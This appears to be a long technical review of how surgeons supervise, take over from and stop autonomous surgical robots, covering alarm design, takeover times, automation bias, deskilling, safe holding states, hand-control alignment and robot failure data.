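People often misjudge why an alarm has sounded. Levendovics and colleagues turned a da Vinci console into a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and tested 15 licensed drivers on it. Each driver typed a text message with their head outside the viewer while the simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. Then an alarm sounded and the driver had to take control. In two of the four scenarios, a pedestrian had stepped into the road, and in the other two, the pedestrian was on the pavement and the alarm was false.

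Only 60% of the drivers correctly blamed the automation after the last scenario, a false alarm on a clear road. False alarms could also do harm, since collisions increased from the first scenario to the second, which combined a false alarm with an oncoming car. Most collisions in the experiment were with the kerb, so the drivers' steering was often the problem.

The robot can supply some of the four answers more easily than others. It records which step it was carrying out and how far each gripper is open, although a closed gripper may be holding nothing. Engineers can estimate in advance how urgent each step is likely to be. The uncertainty is hardest to explain, because most monitors output only a number. A world model such as FoMo-FD can detect that an image doesn't fit the robot's movements without identifying the cause. A classifier trained on labelled errors could name the type of error,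 but only if that type was in its training data. Vision-language models could in principle describe the problem in a sentence, but so far they detect surgical errors poorly.

A vague but accurate warning, such as "problem at the left instrument", is better than a specific diagnosis that may be wrong. The warning should also be short. At 150 words a minute, a spoken message of 20 words takes eight seconds, while one of five words takes two. Further detail can go on the screen.

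### A single alarm or a continuous display

A continuous display of the robot's confidence would let the surgeon see it falling and get ready before the request to take over, whereas an alarm gives no information until the score passes the threshold. This could be valuable when a problem develops over several seconds, as when a needle gradually works loose.

However, the display can mislead the surgeon if the score behind it is wrong. In the guidewire tests with 3D-printed veins, the estimated risk would often have warned a surgeon of likely failure while the robot was doing well. The opposite error is worse, because if a policy confidently mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct, the display would show high confidence just before the robot cut the wrong duct.

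*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability shown to two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify. FoMo-FD's score isn't a probability, and a surgeon couldn't tell what a rise from 2,100 to 2,400 meant for the patient.

Levendovics and colleagues cite a driving study by Lee, Rheem and colleagues (2023), in which drivers overrode the car less often when it showed them its view of the surroundings. They present this as a safety gain, which it is if the drivers stopped making unnecessary interventions, but a reassuring display could also discourage necessary ones.

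A continuous display of the robot's current step and next planned movement would probably be more useful, with the alarm kept for moments when the surgeon should act. Thompson and colleagues point out that a supervisor deciding when to intervene must accurately predict what the robot will do next. An outline of the planned cut would make that much easier than a confidence bar would, and would give the surgeon a chance to spot a mistake the robot makes with high confidence. However, the outline could cover only the movement that a learned policy has already produced, which may last a second or less.

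### Sound, vision and touch

Sound can reach a surgeon who is looking elsewhere, but it conveys little unless it is speech, and everyone else in the room hears it too. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) simulated cardiac arrests during robotic operations. While removing a Hugo robot from the dummy patient, teams touched its contact strips and set off warning sounds in six of nine simulations. The researchers saw no effect on the resuscitation but suspect the noise could make communication harder and add to the stress.

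A visual warning can show the surgeon exactly where something is wrong, but only if the surgeon looks at it. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes an industrial robot that an operator controlled remotely after its bolt driver failed. The operator completed the task in 19 of 20 trials. In the other trial, the robot collided with itself and the operator didn't notice, even though the screen showed the robot's whole posture. In surgery, a warning would be easier to notice beside the instrument tip, where the surgeon is probably looking, but it shouldn't cover the tissue.

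A vibration warning in the hand controls works in a noisy room and doesn't block the view. It fails if the surgeon has let go of the controls, which is likely during a long autonomous step. On a console with force feedback, the surgeon might also mistake a vibration for contact with tissue, and a strong one could shake the surgeon's hands just as they take control.

These strengths suggest using sound to get the surgeon's attention, the screen to explain the problem, and a brief vibration to confirm that the hand controls are active. This is a design judgement, since nobody seems to have compared the three types of signal in surgeons supervising an autonomous robot.

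### Why supervision makes surgeons less ready

People are poor at watching for long periods when little happens. Something like this already happens in operating rooms. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that the bedside team can become disengaged because the surgeon at the console controls more of the instruments, leaving them less to do. An autonomous robot would put the surgeon in a similar position.

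Trust also grows with every success. If a robot fails in one operation out of 100, about 37% of surgeons (0.99 to the power of 100) would see no failure in their first 100 operations. Their trust would be reasonable in most operations, which is why it is hard to correct. *The digital scalpel* draws on research in aviation, nuclear power and process control to argue that operators become worse at detecting a system's errors once they trust it enough.

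False alarms reduce surgeons' trust in the monitor but don't necessarily make them more attentive to the robot, so a surgeon could easily come to distrust the alarms while still trusting the robot too much. When a robot seldom fails, most alarms are likely to be false, and a surgeon would soon learn to dismiss them, which is called alarm fatigue. If the surgeon came to ignore half of all alarms, real and false alike, a monitor that detects 95.6% of failures would bring the surgeon in for only about 48% of them.

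How quickly this would happen with a surgical robot is unknown. The drivers at the da Vinci console took about as long to respond in later scenarios as in earlier ones, but each heard only two false alarms, as many as a surgeon might hear in a week.

### How often surgeons accept wrong suggestions

A surgeon who is paying attention may still defer to the machine. In an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy*, Morais, Godbole and colleagues (2026) showed 19 surgeons still images from 20 points in robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays suggesting where to cut. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions, or 60.6%, according to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter. They accepted correct suggestions 76.9% of the time, and their overall accuracy was 65.4%.

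The surgeons were only 16 percentage points more likely to accept a correct suggestion than a wrong one, which is more worrying than the 60.6% by itself. The published percentages are consistent with 160 correct suggestions and 71 wrong ones. If those totals are right, a surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have been correct 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons in the experiment.

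The experiment tested whether surgeons accept advice, not whether they can take over from a moving robot. The overlays came from a mock AI and were shown on still images, which leave out the movement and changes of angle that surgeons use to identify structures. Surgeons might therefore recognise more of the errors in an operation. But surgeons in the experiment had to decide on each suggestion, whereas a surgeon supervising a robot has to notice when a decision is needed, because the robot doesn't stop at each cut unless engineers have designed it to.

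The acceptance rate also overstates automation bias, because some surgeons might have chosen the same wrong line without any advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) uses a stricter measure, counting only cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct independent judgement. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI support, and the rate of automation bias was 7%. The AI improved the experts' performance overall. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which matters because handovers often happen under time pressure.

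The two figures measure different things in different tasks, so 7% is not a better estimate of what surgeons would do. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect in 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The first ten suggestions they received were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

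All this weakens the case for asking the surgeon to confirm the robot's choice before it cuts a duct. If the robot highlights the common bile duct and shows the prompt "Is this the cystic duct?", many surgeons may wrongly agree. It would be safer for the surgeon to mark the cystic duct first, without seeing the robot's choice, and for the robot to go ahead only if the two match. The surgeon may still make the same mistake as the robot, since the anatomy can mislead both, but the robot's answer won't have influenced the surgeon's.

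### How long a takeover takes

No published study seems to have measured how long surgeons take to regain control from a robot that is operating on tissue by itself. The studies of autonomous assistants that Colan and colleagues reviewed mostly report workload, task time and ease of use. Battaglia and colleagues found no studies of how full or partial autonomy affects patients' outcomes.

The closest surgical equivalent is probably dual-console training, in which a trainee operates at one console while an experienced surgeon watches at another and can take control. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* lists a study by Crusco and colleagues that suggests trainers might be able to intervene faster with two consoles, but the study didn't measure how quickly they intervened. Hospitals with dual consoles could measure this without an autonomous robot.

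Driving research has many more figures. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, defines takeover time as the interval from the start of the request to the start of manual driving, and warns that researchers use the terms inconsistently. Some of the available times are:

| Situation | Time to take control | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers texting at a da Vinci console, emergency alarm | About 2.7 to 2.8 seconds on average | Levendovics and colleagues |
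| Drivers in non-urgent handovers | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds | Earlier research cited by Levendovics and colleagues |
| Operator of the bolting robot, including stopping it | 3 to 10 seconds | *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* |

These times show when a person starts to act, not when they understand the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Tan and Zhang found that situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. A short warning makes people hurry, which seems to leave them less time to understand what is happening.

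Levendovics and colleagues found no link between how quickly drivers took control and whether they crashed. Drivers with higher awareness scores crashed less often in the last two scenarios, with correlations of −0.60 and −0.55. The researchers conclude that comprehension matters more than perception alone, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Across all four scenarios, the correlation was only −0.23 and not statistically significant. Testing the scenarios separately gave the researchers four chances to find a link, and neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. The drivers also answered the awareness questions after each scenario, so a crash could have affected what they remembered.

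A takeover request may not give a person even the minimum time to react. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars that drifted out of their lanes. One issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. The average driver needs about 2.7 seconds to react, so the requests came far too late. A surgical monitor that raises its alarm only once the scissors have begun to close would also warn too late.

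### Whether surgery is like driving

Supervising surgeons have some advantages over the drivers in these experiments. They should be watching the operation rather than typing a message, and *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* confirms that other tasks generally make drivers slower to take over. Surgeons are also specialists who know the procedure. Many surgical problems can wait, whereas a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second.

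In other ways, the surgeon's task is harder. A driver can often make the situation safer by braking, but stopping the instruments doesn't stop an artery from bleeding. The surgeon may have to work out what several instruments are holding and choose which one to move first. A steering wheel also directly controls the car's direction, while a surgeon's hands may not match the position of the instruments when control passes.

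The driving times therefore can't be used as estimates for surgery, but surgeons, like drivers, can probably start acting before they understand the problem. A surgeon might be able to grasp the controls and press a pedal within three seconds, yet it would be unsafe to assume that they can operate well by then. A robot designed around the surgeon's reaction time would allow too little time for a safe takeover. How much more time the surgeon can have depends on how well the robot can hold the tissue in the meantime.

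### Loss of skill

Good warnings and full attention won't help a surgeon who has forgotten how to do the task. The best-known evidence that automation can weaken clinical skill comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen.

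In the three months before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI.

The study was observational and compared different patients, so something other than AI may explain the result. Critics pointed to the workload, since the total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors may miss more. Three months also seems too short to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully, a habit that would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

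The study also measured only how well doctors spot growths, not their manual skill, because they still steered the camera themselves. A surgeon supervising an autonomous robot would lose practice at both skills. If the surgeon oversaw 200 gallbladder removals a year and had to take over the clipping in 1% of them, they would place clips by hand in only two operations, both after something had gone wrong.

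Hospitals could have surgeons do some operations entirely by hand. If they did one in ten, this surgeon would get 20 ordinary cases a year. But if the robot is safer than the surgeon, those 20 patients bear a higher risk so that the surgeon can practise.

Simulation avoids that problem and improves performance in emergencies. In Hübler and colleagues' simulated cardiac arrests, six teams took an average of 58 seconds to begin chest compressions in the first round and 32 seconds in the third, which came unannounced three to five months later. The share of teams that clearly announced the emergency rose from 33% to 83%. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a study by Zattoni and colleagues in which 20 simulations cut the time to convert a robotic prostate operation to open surgery by 55.2%.

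These exercises trained teams to get a robot out of the way, not to take over a half-finished task from it. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) points out that even for that simpler emergency, no standard protocol is in wide use. Training for handover would have to start in the middle of a task, with tissue already in the grippers and a fault that the surgeon hasn't seen develop. A suitable test, proposed for trainees in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, is whether they still perform well when the guidance is removed. Experienced surgeons who supervise robots should have to pass it regularly too.

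## Keeping the patient safe while control changes hands

Until the surgeon takes control after an alarm, the robot's instruments are still inside the patient and may be gripping, piercing or pulling on tissue. The safe holding state is what the robot does with them during that time. A good holding state keeps the robot from doing further harm and slows any harm that has already begun.

### Why stopping is not always safe

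Safety rules for machines usually treat stopping as safe. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the main standards for industrial robots assume a fail-passive safe state, meaning that the robot becomes harmless when it shuts down. This suits a welding arm bolted to the floor, but a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride can fall over, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*. In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) warn that a surgical robot powering down during an operation could cause injury or death.

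The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, while category 2 keeps the power on after the stop. Gao and colleagues point out that cutting the power can release a load, which in surgery may be an artery. According to *PSM teleoperation*, in the documentation for the dVRK research robot, the software makes the jaws squeeze harder by commanding them to close past the point where they meet. Losing motor power would therefore presumably relax the grip. For a robot holding tissue, a category 2 stop is usually the better starting point.

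*ARC-2* (2026), a paper on regulatory compliance, notes that the EU's AI Act requires a stop procedure that halts the system in a safe state. It also describes a standard for self-driving vehicles that weighs the risk of stopping against the risk of continuing. In surgery, the balance between these risks changes from one step to the next, and two instruments in the same patient may need different holding states.

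### Four ways to hold

During a handover, the robot can freeze, holding the instrument still. It can hold a steady force, letting the instrument move so that its push or pull on the tissue stays the same. It can also let go or withdraw. The table compares these options in four situations. Its judgements are based on the mechanics of each case, and nobody has tested the options side by side.

| Situation | Freeze | Hold a steady force | Let go | Withdraw |
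|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser or radiation beam | Safe once the beam is off | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Safe but unnecessary |
| Needle halfway into a lung | The moving lung tears against the needle | Better than freezing, but may push the needle deeper | Usually best | Stops the tearing, but means another insertion |
| Half-closed clip on an artery | Limits the bleeding, but tugs if the artery moves | Usually best | The clip may slip off | May tear the artery |
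| Grasper pulling on an organ that moves with breathing | The pull rises and falls with each breath | Usually best, within limits | The organ drops back and may hide the problem | Tears tissue unless the jaws open first |

Interrupting a treatment beam is relatively simple because switching it off ends its effect on the patient, and the team can usually deliver the rest of the treatment later. Brief interruptions can add very little to treatment time. *Current Research Status of Respiratory Motion for Thorax and Abdominal Treatment* describes a focused ultrasound experiment in which a robotic arm followed simulated breathing and the system timed the pulses to match. The positioning error fell by 89%, while the treatment took at most 1% longer.

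Freezing a robot during a handover can injure the patient if the robot is holding a needle in the lung. *A Patient-Mounted, Telerobotic Tool for CT-Guided Percutaneous Interventions* (Walsh, Hanumara and colleagues, 2008) describes how the outer end of a biopsy needle waves back and forth as the patient breathes, because the lung moves relative to the skin. Holding the needle still would lacerate the lung, so the paper's robot, Robopsy, grips it only while tilting or inserting it. Robopsy also sits on the patient's body, so it moves with a patient who suddenly sits up. Withdrawing the needle would also prevent laceration, but repeated manipulation increases the risk of a collapsed lung.

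A robot can loosen its hold on an instrument and still keep some control over it. The European Patent Office's *Gripper for Robotic Image Guided Needle Insertion* (2020) describes a gripper that can either release the needle completely or keep its movement within limits.

*Integrated Respiratory Sensing and Gated Control for Autonomous Needle Insertion* (Huang, Bohley and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a robot that inserts the needle by itself. A collar tightens around the needle to drive it in at a suitable point in the breathing cycle, then loosens so that the needle can move with the chest. In eight volunteers, the chest moved an average of 4.98 mm during a breath lasting 4.03 seconds. A hiccup can move it within 35 milliseconds, so the researchers set a target of 5 milliseconds for the robot's reaction. Protection against a hiccup has to be built into the mechanism because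 no surgeon could take over that quickly. Even FoMo-FD, the best monitor in the surgical comparison, took 0.98 seconds on average to raise an alarm.

A grasper has the opposite problem, because letting go would drop the organ. If the grasper freezes, its pull depends on how far the organ moves:

F = F₀ + kx

Here F₀ is the pull at the moment of freezing, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and x is the distance the organ has since moved away. Suppose the grasper pulls with 1 newton, the stiffness is 0.2 newtons per millimetre, and a breath moves the organ by 10 mm (invented figures). The frozen grasper's pull triples to 3 newtons. A grasper that holds a steady force moves with the organ, and the pull stays at 1 newton. But if the tissue tears or slips out of the jaws, nothing resists the pull and the arm speeds up, so the robot also needs limits on how fast and how far the grasper can move.

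The team can sometimes stop the organ from moving instead. In pig experiments in *Semi-automatic puncture robotic system based on real-time multi-modal image fusion*, an assistant paused the ventilator for the few seconds a doctor took to insert a needle. Such a pause could make freezing the robot safer during a short handover, but somebody has to remember to ask for it, and the patient soon needs to breathe again.

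The clip applier, the instrument that squeezes the clip shut, caused the problem with the half-closed clip but is also limiting it. If the applier opens, the clip may slip off. If it squeezes harder, it may finish closing the clip, or it may cut into an artery caught at an angle. Keeping the force constant until a surgeon has looked avoids both risks. Ryan and colleagues asked specialists how to remove a robot from a patient in an emergency. All 40 who voted on the question agreed that an arm controlling bleeding should stay in place until the team has another way to control it. This is expert opinion about teleoperated robots, not results in patients, but the reasoning applies equally to autonomous robots.

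The right holding state depends on what each instrument is holding, and the robot may be wrong about this. If a gripper has dropped the artery, squeezing can't limit the bleeding. A frozen camera may both set off the alarm and prevent the robot from using the image to follow an organ. Gao and colleagues recommend fallback responses that don't depend on the component that has failed. In surgery, that means choosing a holding state for each step in advance and relying on simple measurements, such as the jaw angle and the force on the arm, more than on the policy's interpretation of the image.

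### The time budget

A handover succeeds only if it is faster than the harm:

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ < H

The four times are how long it takes to detect the fault, warn the surgeon, have the surgeon understand the problem and respond, and transfer control. H is the time from the start of the fault until serious harm becomes unavoidable. The example of the half-closed clip shows how to use the formula, although some of the times have to be guessed.

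| Stage | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the fault | 1.0 | Measured: FoMo-FD's average delay on laboratory tasks |
| The robot warns the surgeon | 2.0 | Assumed: a spoken message of five words |
| The surgeon takes hold of the controls | 2.7 | Measured by Levendovics and colleagues, but in drivers using a da Vinci console converted into a driving simulator |
| The surgeon works out what is wrong | 7.0 | Assumed |
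| Control passes to the surgeon | 3.0 | Assumed |
| Total | 15.7 | |

Suppose the artery leaks 0.5 ml of blood per second while the applier squeezes the clip, and 2 ml per second once it lets go. Suppose also that after 20 ml has leaked, the blood hides the artery from the camera and the surgeon can no longer repair it safely through small cuts.

If the robot lets go when the alarm sounds, the artery has already lost 0.5 ml and loses the other 19.5 ml in just under 10 seconds. H is then about 10.7 seconds, and the surgeon gains control 5 seconds too late. If the robot keeps squeezing, H is 40 seconds and the surgeon has 24 seconds to spare. The holding state makes more difference here than a faster surgeon would. Even if the surgeon understood the problem in half the time, the handover would take 12.2 seconds, which is still too long if the robot has let go.

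A holding state can maintain a grip only if the robot has not already let go. If the policy normally opens the applier 1.5 seconds after closing a clip, an alarm after 2 seconds comes too late to keep it closed. FoMo-FD's average delay would be short enough, but its delays varied widely. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a hazard analysis of a breast-imaging robot, recommends setting a maximum time for detecting a fault. For the clip, that maximum would be 1.5 seconds. It would be simpler to make the robot wait a few more seconds before opening the applier, which would add very little time to the operation and let the monitor finish checking for a fault.

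The same hazard analysis suggests that a fault should last for several readings before it triggers a stop, so that a brief sensor glitch doesn't interrupt the robot. This is sensible, but waiting for those readings uses some of the available time.

The total of 15.7 seconds is only an illustration, because it combines averages from unrelated experiments with guesses. A real design should also allow for slow handovers, because if the average handover only just fits the time available, roughly half will be late.

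### Matching the hand controls to the instruments

In teleoperation, the instruments follow the surgeon's hands, so the two stay matched. When the robot operates by itself, the instruments move while the hand controls stay still. At the handover, the surgeon's hand may be pointing down while the instrument points left with an artery in its jaws. If the instrument immediately copied the hand, it would swing round and could tear the artery.

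The dVRK has to deal with a similar mismatch whenever teleoperation starts. Its software handles position, direction and grip separately.

For position, the software copies only the hand's movement since the transfer:

p = p₀ + s(h − h₀)

Here p is the instrument's position, h is the hand control's position, and p₀ and h₀ are their positions when the surgeon takes control. The scale s makes the instrument's movements smaller than the hand's. At the start h equals h₀, so the instrument stays where it is. Suppose the instrument is at 40 mm, the hand control is at 100 mm and s is 0.2. Multiplying the hand control's absolute position by s would send the instrument to 20 mm, a jump of 20 mm. With the dVRK's method, the instrument stays at 40 mm until the hand control moves, and reaches 42 mm when the hand control reaches 110 mm.

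Direction has to match more closely, because surgeons expect the instrument to point where their hand points. Motors in the wrist of the dVRK's hand control therefore rotate the control, rather than the instrument, until the two directions are within 5 degrees of each other, the default limit given in dVRK's *Teleoperation*. The software saves the remaining difference and corrects for it from then on. Without this correction, the instrument would jump by up to 5 degrees at the start. A tip 10 mm beyond the joint would then move by up to about 0.9 mm, which is enough to matter beside a bile duct.

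The alignment can fail if the surgeon grips the control too tightly for the motors to turn it, which seems particularly likely in an emergency. The dVRK also has no sensor to detect whether someone is holding the control, so the surgeon has to wiggle their fingers slightly to show that they are ready. This is a useful safeguard against handing over control when nobody is at the console, but it doesn't show whether the surgeon understands the situation.

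A US patent describes an alternative called ratcheting. The surgeon can start with the hand and instrument misaligned, and the system reduces the misalignment only as the hand moves, so the instrument never moves by itself. This could save time in an emergency, but at first the instrument won't point where the surgeon's hand is pointing, which could confuse a surgeon who has just taken over.

Grip is the most dangerous mismatch if the instrument is pinching an artery. The dVRK can't force the surgeon's fingers to match the jaws, so it limits how fast the jaws move until the two angles agree. Suppose the jaws are closed, the surgeon's fingers are 30 degrees apart and the limit is 15 degrees per second (invented figures). The surgeon has 2 seconds before the jaws open to 30 degrees, but the artery could start to bleed much sooner. A safer handover would keep the jaws closed until the surgeon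 has squeezed the control to match them.

The force on tissue can change suddenly at takeover even if the instrument's position doesn't. A motorised arm pulls on tissue because its commanded position is slightly beyond its actual one. If an arm pulls with 2 newtons and its motors supply 1 newton for every millimetre of difference, the commanded position is 2 mm beyond the actual one. Software that started teleoperation from the actual position would reduce the pull to zero, and an organ the arm was holding up would drop. The dVRK starts from the commanded position, which should preserve the pull. A robot that was holding a steady force would need to calculate the equivalent commanded position before teleoperation started.

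The dVRK's developers describe its teleoperation as an example for researchers and acknowledge that it isn't yet as good as Intuitive's clinical version. Once the surgeon has control, the software doesn't check whether the instrument can reach the position it is told to move to, and the surgeon can't feel through the controls when the instrument hits an obstacle. Faulty signals are another danger. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) reports that in tests on a research robot, occasional out-of-range signals from the hand controls sometimes made the instruments jump slightly. Limiting how far an instrument can move in each control cycle would reduce the damage from such errors.

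The surgeon has only two hands, while a robot may be using three instruments. The surgeon should first take the instruments needed for the repair and leave the instrument pinching the artery in its holding state. The screen should clearly show which instruments the surgeon controls.

Returning control to the robot needs similar care. The surgeon may have moved tissue or added a clip, so the robot's old plan may no longer fit. Gao and colleagues say a robot must check new observations before it reuses a plan. They also describe ThriftyDAgger, a method that gives control back only when the robot's proposed action agrees with the person's and its estimated risk has fallen below a separate threshold. Setting this threshold below the one for takeover helps prevent control from switching back and forth when the risk is close to the limit. The surgeon should still make the final decision, since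 a policy that is wrong about the anatomy may estimate a low risk.

### When the robot itself fails

All of this assumes that the robot still works. If an arm, the camera or the control system fails, the surgeon may be unable to take over by teleoperation. The surgeon then has to convert, which means finishing the operation with ordinary laparoscopic instruments or through a larger cut.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of such failures, analysed 10,624 reports sent to the FDA between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Its data are now more than a decade old. Surgeons converted to non-robotic surgery in 7.3% of the reported events and restarted the system in 3.1%. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period, so the 780 reported conversions amount to roughly 1 in 2,200 operations.

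The true rate is probably much higher. Alemzadeh and colleagues also reviewed studies by individual hospitals, in which robots malfunctioned in an average of 3% of operations and a malfunction led to conversion in 0.9% of operations, about 20 times the rate in the FDA reports. Later studies of other robots found broadly similar malfunction rates. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports malfunctions in 3.4% of 295 operations with the Senhance robot. In *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1*, surgeons abandoned the robot or converted in 2 of 39 spinal operations, although so few cases make the rate very uncertain.

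System errors and video problems made up 7.4% of the FDA reports but accounted for 59% of the conversions. A system error often means that the robot's safety mechanism has detected a fault it can't correct and stopped the robot, leaving the surgeon without it. Loss of video is worse for an autonomous robot than for a teleoperated one, because the policy, the monitor and the surgeon may all depend on the same camera. A second camera, or a holding state that needs no image, would give the team some protection.

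Delaying a conversion can also cause harm. In one case that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe, an electronic part failed and the robot reported an error that a restart couldn't fix. The surgeon chose to operate the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation took a very long time, the gas that kept the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured.

Converting to open surgery takes longer than the handover in the clip example. In simulated cardiac arrests run by Hübler and colleagues, teams took an average of 37 seconds to begin and finish detaching a da Vinci from a dummy, and 51 seconds for a Hugo. Detaching the da Vinci would therefore use up nearly all of the 40 seconds in the clip example before anyone had opened the abdomen. It may take longer in real operations, since the same staff had previously needed 4.0 minutes to detach a da Vinci from real patients and 5.6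 minutes for a Hugo, though those were not emergencies.

Ryan and colleagues' specialists agreed that the team should normally release instruments from tissue before removing them. If the team switches to an ordinary laparoscopic instrument to control the bleeding, the camera should stay in until they have confirmed that the bleeding is under control. But if nobody can control the bleeding, or the patient's heart or breathing is failing, the instruments should come out immediately. With an autonomous robot, the staff at the table may not know which arm is holding the artery, so the robot should show this continuously on a display that still works if the main console fails.

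More recent reports don't show whether robots have become safer. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in reports on hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021, of which 55.7% were hardware failures during surgery. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 da Vinci reports from 2013 to 2023, and 46% of them involved harm to the patient. This figure can't be compared with the 14% that involved injury or death in the older study, because the newer collection must be a selection. The FDA received more than 5,000 reports on surgical robots in 2013 alone, and the researchers gathered theirs to train software to classify reports, not to measure risk.

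## How the surgeon can stop or correct the robot

If the monitor misses a problem, such as the robot moving towards the wrong duct with high confidence, the patient's safety depends on the surgeon overriding the robot. Overrides range from rejecting a plan to taking over the instruments, and some leave the surgeon with far more work than others.

### Forms of override

| Form | What the surgeon does | What happens to the task |
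|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Rejects the plan, or withholds approval for the next step | It doesn't start |
| Hold-to-run control | Lets go of a pedal or button that has to stay pressed | It stops until the surgeon presses again |
| Pause | Suspends the movement | The robot keeps its plan and can resume |
| Emergency stop | Presses a stop button | It ends, and someone has to reset the robot |
| Correction | Changes the speed, path or target | It continues with the change |
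| Full takeover | Takes over the instruments, or finishes by hand | The surgeon does the rest |

Refusing a step before it starts is the safest way to stop the robot, because the robot hasn't yet done anything to the patient. *Robotic assistance for skull base biopsy* describes a robot, tested on artificial skulls and cadavers, that could drive a needle along a planned path all the way to its target. Instead, it waits at the entry point until the surgeon confirms. The surgeon can first check the needle's tracked position on a screen. A learned policy has no complete path to show, so the surgeon could only approve or refuse the step as a whole.

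A hold-to-run control stops the robot unless somebody keeps pressing it, so the robot stops if the surgeon turns away or faints. Zimmer Biomet's *ROSA Knee with OptimiZe User Manual Surgical Technique* lists the foot pedal of a knee robot as a "Vigilance Device", which suggests this purpose. Some industrial robots have a more refined version, a three-position switch that lets the robot run only in the middle position. The robot stops if the person lets go or clenches, which is useful because a startled person may do either. However, pressing a pedal shows only that someone is there, and it can become a habit during a long operation.

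In *Preliminary clinical experience of robot-assisted surgery in treatment with genioplasty*, the surgeon can stop the chin-drilling robot's movement with a foot switch, which works much like a pause, or make an emergency stop at any time. The arm also stops by itself if a reading passes a threshold, and then returns to a safe position. Automatic withdrawal suits a drill because it can usually back out of the hole it has made, but it would not suit a gripper holding an artery.

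A robot should have a pause control that is easy to use, as well as an emergency stop. If surgeons know that an emergency stop means a long reset, they may hesitate to use it when they only suspect a problem.

Even a perfect stop button lets the robot travel some distance first:

x = v(r + s)

How far an instrument travels before it stops depends on its speed, the time the surgeon takes to notice the problem and press the switch, and the time the robot takes to stop. The biopsy robot's emergency switch stops it within 0.5 seconds. If the needle advances at 5 mm per second and the surgeon takes one second to react (both invented figures), the needle can travel up to 7.5 mm, including 5 mm before the surgeon presses the switch. Slowing the needle near a vessel would therefore help more than improving the switch.

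### Stop controls on bone-milling machines

The TSolution One, the successor to ROBODOC, is in clinical use. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes a manual override button that keeps the surgeon in control of the cutter while the robot mills the bone. According to Innolitics' *TSolution® One Total Knee Application*, the handheld control has a stop button that latches mechanically, so it stays down even if the surgeon's thumb slips off.

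The machine can't tell one type of tissue from another, so only the surgeon can monitor for damage to ligaments and tendons. Because it mills the planned volume whatever is in the way, the surgeon has to hold soft tissue clear of the cutter or stop the robot. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* also makes the surgeon responsible for pressing ROBODOC's emergency stop if anything unexpected happens.

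If the robot stops and the team can't fix the problem, the surgeon finishes the operation with ordinary tools. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports that technical problems led to this in five of the first 100 ROBODOC knee replacements, and that all five conversions were successful. Liow and colleagues report that their hospital in Singapore abandoned the robot in 10% of cases, and they cite a rate of 22% elsewhere. A common cause is that the robot registers the knee as lying outside its reach. Many of these takeovers were therefore responses to a technical fault, so they provide little evidence of how often surgeons overrule a robot that is working.

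The consequences of a takeover also depend on when it happens. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* summarises a study by Chun and colleagues of 22 abandoned ROBODOC procedures. In 12, the team stopped before milling, which wasted time and a CT scan. In the other ten, milling had begun, and the surgeon had to continue from the robot's partly finished cuts.

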